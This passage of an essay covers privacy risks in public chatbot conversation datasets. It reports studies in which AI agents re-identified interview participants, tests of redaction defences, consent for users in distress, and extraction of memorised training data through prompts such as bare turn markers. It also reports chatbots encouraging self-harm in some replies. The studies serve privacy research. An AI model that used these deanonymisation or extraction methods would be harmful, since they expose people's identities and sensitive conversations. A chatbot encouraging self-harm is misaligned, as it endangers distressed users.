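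Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 people and refused or declined to guess for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two. Neither they nor Li could confirm their matches, because the dataset contains no real names to check against.

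### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 987 LinkedIn profiles that people had linked to from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from the accounts, then tested whether software could still match each profile to its account.

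They set the software to offer a match only above a confidence threshold at which 90 per cent of its matches were correct. At that precision, it found the right account for 68.3 per cent of the profiles when there were 1,000 candidates, and for 55.2 per cent when there were 89,000. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their figures probably overstate the risk to most people, since someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to stay anonymous.

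The software did much worse when it had only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users and separated what each had written in a general film forum from what they had written in smaller ones. At the same precision, the software matched 8.5 per cent of the users. The share rose with the number of films a user had mentioned in both places, from 3.1 per cent for one film to 48.1 per cent for ten or more.

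In all these tests, every person had a matching account among the candidates. For cases where some people have none, the researchers calculate precision as:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match among the candidates. The software matches a share T of those people correctly and a share M to the wrong person. F is the share of people without a match whom it wrongly matches to someone. The researchers report, based on a test on Reddit comments, that their software could find at least 9 per cent of the people who have a match at 90 per cent precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one.

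That claim goes beyond what the test could measure. It requires F to be no more than about one in a million, but the test included only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the software wrongly matched none of them, F could plausibly be as high as three in 5,000, in which case fewer than two in every 100 matches would be correct.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, returned to the Anthropic interviews and ran agents on all 1,250. The agents gave a confident answer for 124 on the first pass, but in 60 of these they had only found the dataset itself online. The researchers repeated the search for the promising cases and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews. Repeating the search removes one-off errors, but some matches may still be wrong because an agent can make the same mistake in several runs.

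The researchers then built a test in which they knew the answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work. A language model collected facts from web pages these people had linked to and wrote an invented interview for each person. Reviewers removed any remaining direct identifiers. Volunteers who read a mixture of real and invented interviews told them apart 49.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

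Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of AI models, with results from r/IAmA blocked. The best five named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the interviews. Three models could identify 15 to 28 per cent without web search, using only what they had learned in training, so taking down a web page would not protect everyone. An attacker could also use the models' stated confidence to judge which answers were likely to be right. For the six strongest configurations with search, counting only confident answers raised precision from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent.

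### Why the rates range from 3 to 48 per cent

Most of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted.

| Test | People identified | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 6 | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 25% |
| The same six | 6 | All 125 scientists | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 9 | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 27% |
| The same nine | 9 | All 125 scientists | 7.2% |
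| Wen and Li, real interviews | 43 | All 1,250 participants | 3.4% |
| Wen and Li, invented interviews | About 386 to 397 | 822 people with public web pages | 47.0–48.3% |

The 25 per cent figure is more useful to a scientist deciding whether to describe her thesis to an interviewer, and the 3.4 per cent figure to a curator who wants to know how many people a release exposes. The 3.4 per cent is an estimate that could be too high, because nobody has confirmed the 43 matches, or too low, because Wen and Li used small models for most of that search and discarded inconsistent answers.

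The rate of almost half applies only to people who have described themselves publicly online. Even among them, the models confidently and correctly identified 51 per cent of professors but only 6 per cent of actors, averaged over all configurations. A professor's publications and university are easy to find and often point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

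### What the defences achieved

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the invented interviews. For each one, at least one model had already identified the person. The table shows how often the models still named the right person, averaged over 12 configurations.

| Defence | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar details with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
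| Removing passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Redaction software helped only a little. After it had masked these interviews, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3 per cent of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen interviews that were identifiable, so the figure does not apply to redacted interviews in general. The software changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters because the revealing parts were ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and a period of time.

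False details protected people better, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. A dataset full of false jobs and places would also mislead honest researchers. Removing the identifying passages worked about as well without adding falsehoods.

The privacy instruction, which looks like the most effective defence, mainly stopped the models from giving names. The person's name still appeared in the models' search results in 43.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 76.6 per cent without the instruction. When models withheld a name, 58 per cent of their answers still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to identify them. An AI company could build such an instruction into its service, but a curator can't rely on this, because an attacker can run an open model without the instruction.

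### How far this applies to ordinary conversations

Interviews about work are unusually revealing. Nearly half of the personal details in Wen and Li's invented interviews came out in answers to the first question, about the person's working day. Someone asking a chatbot to correct a spreadsheet formula has no reason to describe their career. Even career talk can be too general to identify anyone. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users who discussed careers in software, probably because many of the comments could have come from any programmer.

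On the other hand, an interview lasts about a quarter of an hour, while some WildChat users left dozens of conversations over many months. Users also paste in documents, which contain more exact details than people usually give in interviews. Chatbots also ask follow-up questions, and Li said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that an AI's questions can lead people to reveal a lot gradually without fully realising it.

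Ko and colleagues found that agents could link redacted records of real AI interactions to specific individuals by checking details against public sources. Li also cites earlier work that matched ChatGPT logs with published articles containing text the chatbot had written, and an article published under the user's own name is an unusually good clue. Neither finding shows what share of the users in a dataset like WildChat an agent could identify. For a typical user with one short conversation, the chance is probably well below the 3.4 per cent in the interviews, but it may be much higher for someone whose many conversations share a hashed address.

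The pharmacist is somewhere in between. She has not published any papers, and a stranger's agent could identify her only if a web page connected her name with the pharmacy. The search could then be short. In Wen and Li's tests, models usually named the right person once that person appeared in the search results.

### Anthropic's response

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the interviews came out, asking it to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, tell participants about the risk, and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified in the dataset's description that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had taken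 no further action by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson later told Northeastern University that none of the responses were attributed to any individual.

Anthropic has a reasonable point about consent, since participants knew that their answers would be public. But the interviewer also told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic may have meant only that it would not name them itself. A participant could easily have understood that nobody would be able to identify them, and redaction would have strengthened that impression.

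Under Anthropic's later, more careful terms, which cover interviews completed from 23 March 2026, the company may publish de-identified responses in line with choices participants make during the session. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, which draws on interviews with 80,508 people, describes the people it quotes only by occupation and country, such as a lawyer in Israel. That description fits thousands of people, but the quotation itself can still contain identifying clues.

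### The ethics of identifying people to test a dataset

Researchers who test a dataset by identifying participants expose a few of them to the harm they are warning about. Participants who agreed to publication did not thereby agree to let a stranger work out their names. The researcher learns who criticised a colleague, and may send the transcript to an AI company and a search service in the process. A wrong match can attribute the criticism to someone who was never interviewed.

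Li argues that the tools are already widely available, so describing the attack in general terms gives attackers little help and lets others prepare. Li published no names, prompts or code. The argument seems a good justification for a first, small test. Netflix's assurances had sounded plausible until outsiders checked them, and in Li's case the checking began within a day of the release.

Researchers who try to identify the same people again need a further reason. Lermen and colleagues, whose university's ethics board approved their study, chose not to identify any truly pseudonymous users of Reddit or Hacker News. They did try to identify the interviewed scientists, and noted that an earlier paper had already done something similar. That is a weak reason, because the first test gave the scientists no say in the second. Wen and Li have a better reason, because only a search of all 1,250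 interviews could give an identification rate for the whole dataset.

Wen and Li's board approved their work as exempt. They told Anthropic about their matches but did not publish them, partly because a mistaken match could implicate an unrelated person. They are also withholding the invented interviews, which contain facts about real people, and plan to let other researchers test models through a controlled service instead.

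Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that data holders should have to show that nobody can link their data to individuals, rather than critics having to show that someone can. For conversation datasets, that would mean testing before release, which Lermen and colleagues also suggest. A curator could ask for volunteers on the consent screen, have an agent try to identify them from their conversations, and privately show each volunteer any name it produced. The volunteers could then confirm or reject the matches, which nobody in the Anthropic tests had a chance to do. The curator could still withhold the conversations that identified them.

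## Conversations by people in distress

If the pharmacist had told the chatbot that she had thought about ending her life, a reader who identified her could learn that too. The public datasets almost certainly contain conversations like that, but nobody knows how many.

### What the released datasets contain

Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 863 of the million are flagged for self-harm. In *WILDCHAT* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues report a self-harm rate of 0.05 per cent for their dataset of the same name. If this is a share of turns, like the paper's main toxicity figures, it comes to about 1,300 of 2.6 million turns (a turn is one user message and its reply).

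Both figures come from OpenAI's moderation software, and neither is a count of people in distress. LMSYS-Chat-1M counts a conversation as flagged if the software flags any message in it, including the chatbot's. The software also misses many harmful messages. When Zheng and colleagues built a test largely from harmful messages that one version had missed, the next version scored only 0.36 out of 1.

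Zhao and colleagues ran a second program, Detoxify, and most of the messages that only one program flagged turned out to be harmful. But Detoxify's categories, such as insults and threats, don't include self-harm, so it could not make up for the self-harm messages that the first program missed.

People in distress often hint at it. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a message whose writer had drafted a farewell letter and wanted a checklist of what else to do before they were gone. The model replied with advice on leaving a job. Even experts disagree about less explicit messages. When one of the study's four expert annotators labeled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labeled it as no crisis about half the time.

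Flags also catch fiction, because a novelist's suicidal character may use the same words as a suicidal person. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, Zhao and colleagues put 61.9 per cent of the English opening prompts in a category that includes creative writing. One user wanted a dialogue between a student and a psychologist about stress.

Fiction and distress are sometimes hard to separate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

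The flags are unreliable for counting these conversations but work well for finding them. Anyone who downloads LMSYS-Chat-1M can list the 863 flagged conversations in seconds. The main public version of WildChat, a later dataset, leaves out conversations labelled toxic, which probably removes the explicit cases but keeps those where the user only hints at distress.

### Consent before and during a crisis

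Some WildChat users may have been calm when they clicked through the consent screen and become desperate an hour later, while others may already have been in crisis. Distress alone does not make someone incapable of deciding what to share, and treating everyone with depression as incapable would be wrong and insulting. But a person in an acute crisis may think of little except getting an answer, and a curator can't tell from two clicks who was in that state.

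Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue against assuming that adults can consent when psychological or situational factors impair their judgement. They were writing about consent to a chatbot's guidance, but their argument applies at least as strongly to publication, which is harder to undo. They also argue that payment and registration barriers should never cut off someone in crisis. A chatbot that requires consent to publication creates a similar barrier, because a desperate person must accept or go without a reply.

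Publishing these conversations may also bring about what the users hoped to avoid. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. They had most often turned to AI because they feared burdening loved ones, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control. Lack of access to care was a less common reason.

Researchers who run live studies can at least respond to a crisis. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a study of AI-led psychiatric interviews, participants could end the chat at any time. If the interviewing program recognised acute danger, it had instructions to stop, direct the person to human or emergency support, and record the event for a human to review. The researchers acknowledge that the program could still miss a crisis.

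Someone who reads a WildChat conversation years later has no contact address for the writer, so they can't offer help or find out whether the writer is still alive. The curator has a better chance to help while the chatbot is running. When software flags a message, the service could show details of local crisis support and withhold the conversation from release. This would not help people whose messages the software missed, but it would take very little effort.

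### Readers who know the writer

On WildChat's search website, a quoted sentence can lead to everything its writer typed from the same IP address. Zhao and colleagues, who built WildChat, quote a user who asks whether it is wrong to feel depressed and then asks for computer code. They chose the example to show how users change topic, and a paraphrase would have worked just as well.

Some readers could find a person's conversation in a dataset without seeing it quoted. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave her husband and describes an argument at her sister's wedding. Redaction removes the names, but her husband was at the wedding and could recognize the argument. He is unlikely to read a million conversations in case one is hers, but if he already monitors her phone, he may know which chatbot she used and can search the dataset for the wedding. If they share an internet connection and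 the curator hashed IP addresses without a secret key, he could instead hash their home IP address and search for the result.

An abusive partner could recognize a woman's conversation from what he remembers. The tests in which AI agents identified strangers do not measure this danger, because the agents relied on public web pages. Delaying publication might protect her plan to leave, but it would not prevent him from retaliating afterwards.

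### Two ways to study a crisis

Researchers can collect text that is already public, as *Between Help and Harm* did, or ask people for their conversations, as *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* did.

| | Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 12 public datasets | Logs from 19 users, supplied by users or relatives |
| Material | 239,606 user inputs, from which they drew a test set of 2,046 | 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations |
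| Chatbot replies studied | New replies from five models | The original replies |
| Ethics review | Judged unnecessary | Approved by a university board |
| Text made public | The data, on GitHub, and examples in the paper | Short quotations and a summary of each user's story |

The 12 datasets included forum posts, counselling transcripts and synthetic conversations, but not LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat. The largest, with 100,000 entries, is synthetic according to its title. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues kept only the user's side and joined each person's messages into one. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the test set into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" category. Of the 2,044 inputs with a settled label, 380 were about suicidal thoughts and 1,231 showed no crisis.

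Each of the five models answered every input three times, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers on a scale the team's experts designed. For inputs about self-harm, it gave the lowest grade, "harmful", to 17.5 per cent of Grok 4 Fast's answers and 1.2 per cent of GPT-5 nano's.

This design is good for comparing models because they all receive the same inputs. It can't show how a real crisis develops over a conversation, what happened to the writer, or in many cases whether the writer was a real person in danger.

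The researchers considered review unnecessary because the text was already public, its original providers had de-identified it, and they contacted nobody. They treated the text as sensitive, did not try to identify anyone, and limited the number of examples. But they quoted inputs word for word and put another copy of the data online, where a forum post may remain available after its author deletes the original. Exact wording matters for an example like the farewell letter, since the model's mistake depended on it, but they could have avoided most of the risk by taking every printed example from the synthetic datasets.

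Moore and colleagues recruited people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some uploaded their logs through a survey in which every question was optional. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifiers before passing the logs on. These people knew what they had written when they agreed to share it, and most could make that decision after the episode was over.

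The researchers had a language model label the messages using 28 categories, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. It flagged 81 messages as suicidal, and two of the researchers read them all and confirmed 69. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers tried to avoid false alarms by flagging only messages that scored at least nine out of ten, and nobody read the rest closely enough to find every miss.

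The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of their responses to these messages, and encouraged self-harm or helped with it in 9.9 per cent. Exchanges tended to run much longer after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, a pattern that only complete logs could show. But the 19 users were self-selected and had no confirmed diagnoses, so the study can't show how common such episodes are or whether the chatbots caused them.

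Moore and colleagues declined to release the logs in full, which makes some of their results hard to check. For example, they say in one place that chatbots encouraged violence after 17 per cent of violent messages, but in others they give the figure as a third. Outsiders could probably recount this from the published labels, but they cannot check the labels' accuracy without the text.

Withholding the logs also did not remove the risk that users would be identified. The paper summarises each user's story, often with quotations, and some users had already appeared in prominent news reports. A relative, or a reader who remembers the news reports, might recognise them.

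### Users who have died

One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so someone else must have supplied that log, presumably a relative or a person acting for the family. The paper quotes several of the user's sentences, and Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, an account for general readers, mentions the death.

Families may have good reasons to share the chatbot log of a relative who has died, since it may show how the chatbot responded in the person's last hours and help prevent another death. But the person might have wanted to keep the log from their family more than from anyone else, and it may contain things about relatives that those relatives were never told. A relative's permission is important, but it can't fully replace the user's own consent.

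Researchers can analyse a person's chat log confidentially, follow any wishes the person left, and publish no more of the text than the finding requires. They can usually describe how the chatbot responded without quoting the user's declarations of love or despair.

The curator of an open dataset does not know which users have died. A mother who came across her son's last conversation in WildChat would have no user account to prove that it was his. The curator should probably accept her request to remove it anyway, because wrongly deleting one conversation does little harm.

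### Whether to leave these conversations out

The argument for including conversations by distressed users is that chatbots will become safer for these users only if researchers can see how chatbots fail them. Zheng and colleagues trained their moderation model on flagged messages, including those about self-harm. If every curator removed such conversations, outside researchers would have to rely on what companies chose to report, and models tested on the remaining data might look safe because the data included no users in danger.

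The strongest evidence for this comes from *DelusionEval* (2026), a follow-up to the Stanford-led study of the 19 users, in which Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed excerpts from 18 people's logs to newer models. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25.0 per cent for the original chatbots. But when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent, an increase that a test built from single messages would have missed.

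However, the same research weakens the case for open release. Eight team members checked the excerpts by hand, and the team released them only to people who accept a use agreement. The team withheld the longer histories because it could not reliably de-identify them. It could still run the experiment and publish the rates, so the public learned about the danger without being able to read the conversations.

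Open datasets are also a poor source of evidence about long spirals. Zhao and colleagues report that WildChat conversations average about two and a half turns, while one person's longest conversation in the Stanford-led study ran to 5,067 messages. Removing distressed users from WildChat would still hinder some research, particularly on brief requests for help, but the dataset contains few if any long spirals to remove.

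The argument for handling these conversations separately is that the people who wrote them bear the risk, while the benefit goes mainly to future users. The writers could lose a job, a relationship or their safety. Most people who download a million conversations want to study coding or train a model, and they would hardly notice if the conversations about suicide were missing.

The work is also manageable. At a minute each, one person could read the 863 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M in under 15 hours. If a more sensitive filter flagged ten times as many, reading them would take about four working weeks. Curators can accept false alarms, because moving a short story out of the open file by mistake harms nobody.

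Separate handling gathers the most sensitive conversations in one place, where a leak would do more damage, and it leaves any that the filter misses in the open file. It still seems clearly better than publishing the conversations openly with a label that helps strangers find them. Curators should keep the separate collection small, tell users about it, and avoid describing the open file as free of distress.

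### Paraphrased quotations

A paper can describe a distressed message without making it searchable. Suppose the pharmacist writes:

> finish at ten then i just sit in the car at the harbour. cant see the point of going home tbh

A researcher might paraphrase the message by writing that one user described staying out after work because going home felt pointless. The paraphrase leaves out the harbour and the time, and searching for its wording would not find the original.

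Paraphrasing can also change the meaning. If a user makes an ambiguous remark and a researcher writes that the user "expressed suicidal thoughts", the paraphrase turns the remark into a clinical judgement that readers can't check. A second researcher should compare each paraphrase with the original. Someone should also search for the paraphrase before publication, because search tools that use embeddings can find the original by its meaning even when the wording differs. Even a careful paraphrase won't hide a distinctive story from someone who was there, such as the user's husband.

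Researchers can also publish labels without any text. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which analysed donated logs, released only yes-or-no labels for each message, with no timestamps or original identifiers. Others can use these labels to reproduce the statistics, but they cannot check whether a joke or prayer was mislabelled, which is an easy mistake to make according to the study.

### Invented conversations

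Synthetic conversations avoid exposing anyone, as long as nobody builds them from a real person's history. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from a representative American health survey, a third of them from people with serious psychological distress. One language model played the person, with instructions to speak casually and treat personal details as private, and another played the chatbot.

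A separate model then recovered between 33 and 41 per cent of each person's profile, which consisted of 21 facts such as age, occupation and use of medication. Of the 240 conversations, 239 revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, as expected when every simulated person was seeking emotional support. Longer conversations and more distressed people did not account for most of the exposure, so a curator can't assume that a short, calm conversation is safe to publish.

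Wang and colleagues could measure accuracy because they knew the right answers. Getting those answers from real people would have required collecting their clinical details. They also compared the conversations with real counselling transcripts and found a similar overall amount of disclosure. But people may talk differently to a chatbot than to a counsellor, and conversations with a similar amount of disclosure can still differ in what people disclose and how.

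Simulations are weaker at revealing problems that nobody has thought of. In several of their logs, Moore and colleagues found users performing rituals to preserve a chatbot's personality. A researcher who had never heard of such rituals would be unlikely to simulate one. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues argue that conversations that arise from a particular person's life may be hard to reproduce in simulated tests.

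*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) combined the two approaches. The researchers built simulated people from chatbot histories that participants had donated, then put the simulated people through invented crises. No participant had to go through a crisis for the study. But the simulated people included details from the participants' lives, and the researchers warn that long histories can still identify someone after de-identification. Curators who release such characters should therefore protect them much as they would the original conversations.

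### Asking people who have been through a crisis

Curators can learn what people in distress would accept by asking people who have recovered, many of whom are willing to talk about it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis and interviewed mental health advocates and practitioners. The researchers often used everyday terms instead of clinical ones, partly out of respect for how participants understood their own experiences. The research team for *Between Help and Harm* included people with lived experience, who helped design the grading scale and label the messages.

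These studies were mainly about how people use chatbots and how chatbots should respond, not what should happen to the conversations afterwards. Before releasing a dataset, a curator could show a panel of people with such experience invented conversations, each with a proposed redaction or paraphrase, and ask which changes they would accept if the words were their own. The panel should include people who have left abusive partners and people bereaved by suicide, because they may recognise dangers that someone who has experienced only depression would miss.

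Such a panel could not consent on behalf of WildChat's users, and its members would probably disagree with one another. Some may want what they wrote in a crisis to help other people, while others may want no one to read it. A curator can accommodate both only by asking each person, preferably some time after the crisis, and leaving out the conversations of anyone who doesn't reply.

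## What training on the conversations adds to the risk

While WildChat is public, training a model on the pharmacist's letter adds little to her exposure, because anyone can download the letter and read it. Training matters more if the curators later delete the letter, because models already trained on it would stay the same and may retain traces of it.

### How a conversation becomes training data

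Developers first pre-train a language model, which means training it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers like a chatbot. They mostly use conversation datasets for fine-tuning.

| Step | What remains of the pharmacist's conversation |
|---|---|
| The developer selects conversations | All of it or none of it |
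| A newer model writes new replies (optional) | Her letter, word for word, and a new short version of it |
| Software marks where each message begins and splits long conversations | The same text, usually without the time, country and hashed address |
| Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | No separate copy, but possibly some memorised phrases |

Zheng and colleagues point out that users' prompts are valuable on their own, because other models can regenerate the answers. But new answers don't protect the user. A shorter version of the pharmacist's letter still has to explain why she needs leave, so it will probably mention her treatment again. If a developer trains on several models' answers to her prompt, her treatment appears several times in the training data.

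Early experiments showed that real conversations worked well as training material. In 2023, developers trained Vicuna on ShareGPT conversations. Zhao and colleagues then used Vicuna's training settings to fine-tune Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on WildChat. Their model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna and 7.94 for GPT-3.5.

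Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same size of Llama 2 on 45,000 LMSYS conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which raised its score from 3.95 to 6.03. A version trained on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by users' votes, scored 5.86. They attribute the gap to the open models' weaker answers, which helps explain why later developers kept the prompts and replaced the answers.

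Those chatbots are long obsolete, but the prompts are still useful. Re-Wild, an open training mixture that Feuer and Hegde built from WildChat's prompts in 2025, outperformed Ai2's Tulu 3 mixture with 40 per cent as many examples. Nobody can list every model trained on a conversation dataset, because many developers don't publish their training data.

### Why models memorise some details

A model fine-tuned on thousands of letters to employers may get better at writing them without being able to reproduce any single letter. That improvement alone doesn't reveal the pharmacist's treatment to anyone. Training exposes her only if the model has memorised something specific to her and someone can extract it, meaning get the model to repeat it.

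Rare strings are especially at risk. A model can learn to predict "I am writing to request" from many letters, but nothing else in the data helps it predict the rota login "Tide-4471". It can get better at predicting the login only by memorizing it, and each repetition strengthens that memory. A user who pastes the same signature or settings file into every conversation is therefore more exposed than someone who mentions a detail once.

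The size of the training set and the point at which a text appears in training also affect how well a model memorises the text. *Hubble* (2025) compared models that had book passages, biographies and other texts inserted into their pre-training data with otherwise identical models. Models memorised a password that appeared once in a smaller training set better than the same password in a larger one. They could also forget sensitive text that they saw early and not again. The paper recommends mixing such text into a larger training set and putting it early in training. Fine-tuning on conversations does roughly the opposite, since the dataset is small and comes late, and developers often make more than one pass through it (three for WildLlama).

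*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to measure memorisation. A researcher can give the model the first half of a training text and check whether it produces the second half. Alternatively, the researcher can compare models trained with and without a particular text, x:

memorisation of x = average score on x when trained with it − average score on x when trained without it

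Suppose models trained on the pharmacist's letter complete its last sentence correctly 30 per cent of the time, and models that never saw it do so 10 per cent of the time. Memorisation accounts for 20 percentage points, and guessing for the rest. A researcher who tested only the first group would overstate the danger. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites the same concern about tests whose prompts hint at the answer.

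### What researchers have extracted

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the situation most like a user's prompt. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the reports but not in the plans, so the task did not require the models to learn them. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) before a name and checked whether it produced the right name next.

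The smallest Llama model produced the right name only once, the same as before fine-tuning. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, it succeeded 91 times, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. But it produced only 15 different names in each case, and it averaged about 46 successes over repeated training runs. A larger Llama model fell from 83 successes to 48 after fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that models can learn names from inputs alone, but not that they recite patients' names freely.

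How often a name appeared in the reports explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Curators should still remove duplicates, but they should not assume that a detail is safe because it appears only once.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generated a message. This required no knowledge of the training text. They repeated it a million times and compared the results with the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Matching by spelling found almost no copies, while matching by embeddings, which tolerates small changes, found at least ten times as many.

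For privacy, the spelling matters more than that comparison suggests. In one of the researchers' near-copies, the model reproduced a maths question but changed some of the wrong options, which is still copying if the concern is the question's commercial value. A letter about alcohol treatment with a different job, town and employer might also score as a near-copy, but it would not expose the pharmacist. The attack also requires control over the markers, which users of a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT don't normally have.

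A model that passes such a test may still fail it later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained small models on names and email addresses from the Enron company's published emails, then on unrelated text until the models gave fewer of the addresses. They then had each model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the guesses it was most confident in. In one comparison, this raised the share of target addresses that a model gave correctly from 42 to 63 per cent. The same procedure produced no gain in a matching model that had never seen the addresses, so the improvement was not just better guessing.

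Work email addresses follow patterns, and recovery was much weaker for random pairings, so the pharmacist's password would probably be harder to recover this way than her email address. But anyone can fine-tune an open model after its release, so the developer's own tests cannot establish what it will reveal.

For WildChat, the main danger is probably the sensitive data that redaction missed. A model trained only on the redacted text cannot have learned a masked name from it, but it may have learned a name or key that the software missed. The curators removed more data after outsiders reported sensitive examples, but this did not change models trained on the earlier files.

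### Research and commercial products

Someone who agrees to help research may not want to help build a product. WildChat's notice mentioned commercial products, so its users formally accepted that use. But many people who use a chatbot run by researchers would not expect a company to sell something trained on their conversations.

It isn't clear how much the distinction matters to users, since respondents to Tran and colleagues' survey rated a public research dataset and product improvement about the same. The pharmacist loses nothing if a commercial assistant becomes slightly better at shortening letters. She would have more reason to object if an insurer used her conversation to train software that recognises applicants with a drinking problem. How the product is used seems a better test than whether somebody profits from it.

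Licences can forbid commercial training, as ShareChat's does, but a developer can get around this without using the dataset directly. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 930,000 examples extracted from another model. On most of their tests, it did about as well as a model trained on the original data, though it was noticeably worse at following instructions. A company that trains on an open model's output may therefore benefit indirectly from conversations it had no permission to use, possibly without knowing it.

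### Removing a conversation from a model

The only sure way to remove a conversation's influence on a model is to retrain the model without it. This is affordable for a model like WildLlama, which its makers trained on four graphics processors, but a large company could not afford to do it each time someone asks for a chat to be deleted. The practical compromise is to leave deleted conversations out of the next model's training data. If the model is open, retraining cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

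Developers need to know which conversations to leave out of training. A curator could publish the identifiers of deleted records, but anyone with an old copy of the dataset could use that list to find the most sensitive conversations. Listing many records removed for harmless reasons as well, such as duplication, would make the list less revealing.

Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative in which the developer adjusts a finished model so that it is less likely to produce chosen text. Szep and colleagues compared it with three other protections on the hospital reports. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise during training. Preference training shows the model pairs of texts and trains it to prefer the one with the names masked. Regularisation penalises the model for memorising names during fine-tuning, but it made the smallest Llama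 model reveal more of them. That model completed names correctly 6,841 times in one run, compared with 91 after ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives averages for unlearning, differential privacy and preference training.

| Method, smallest Llama model | Names correctly completed, average over several runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 |
| Preference training | 31.0 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 |
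| Differential privacy | 27.3 |

The researchers say the best result, a cut of about 40 per cent, leaves substantial room for improvement. That seems slightly harsh, since the model completed 25 names before it was trained on the reports, so differential privacy removed most of the increase. Results also depended on the model. On a larger Llama model, differential privacy didn't reduce the count, while preference training cut it from 48 to 3.

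The unlearning test used different names from those the researchers later tried to extract, so it measured whether the model revealed less personal information in general, rather than whether a developer can erase one person's record. *Sleeping Secrets* is more encouraging, because its attack recovered far less after explicit unlearning. But Li and colleagues cite work in which later fine-tuning brought back information that a model had apparently unlearned. Unlearning is worth doing when retraining is too expensive, but a developer should not tell the pharmacist that it has deleted her letter from the model.

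### Companies that train on their own users' chats

If the pharmacist had used an ordinary ChatGPT account, her letter would not be in a public dataset, but OpenAI could have trained on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. Anthropic instead makes users choose. When it changed its terms, it told existing users that after 8 October 2025 they could not continue using Claude until they had chosen whether to allow training (Anthropic, 2025). They could refuse and still use the chatbot, whereas WildChat's users could not use theirs without agreeing to publication.

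The table covers personal accounts in 2026. Its sources also include OpenAI's help page about consumer services, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
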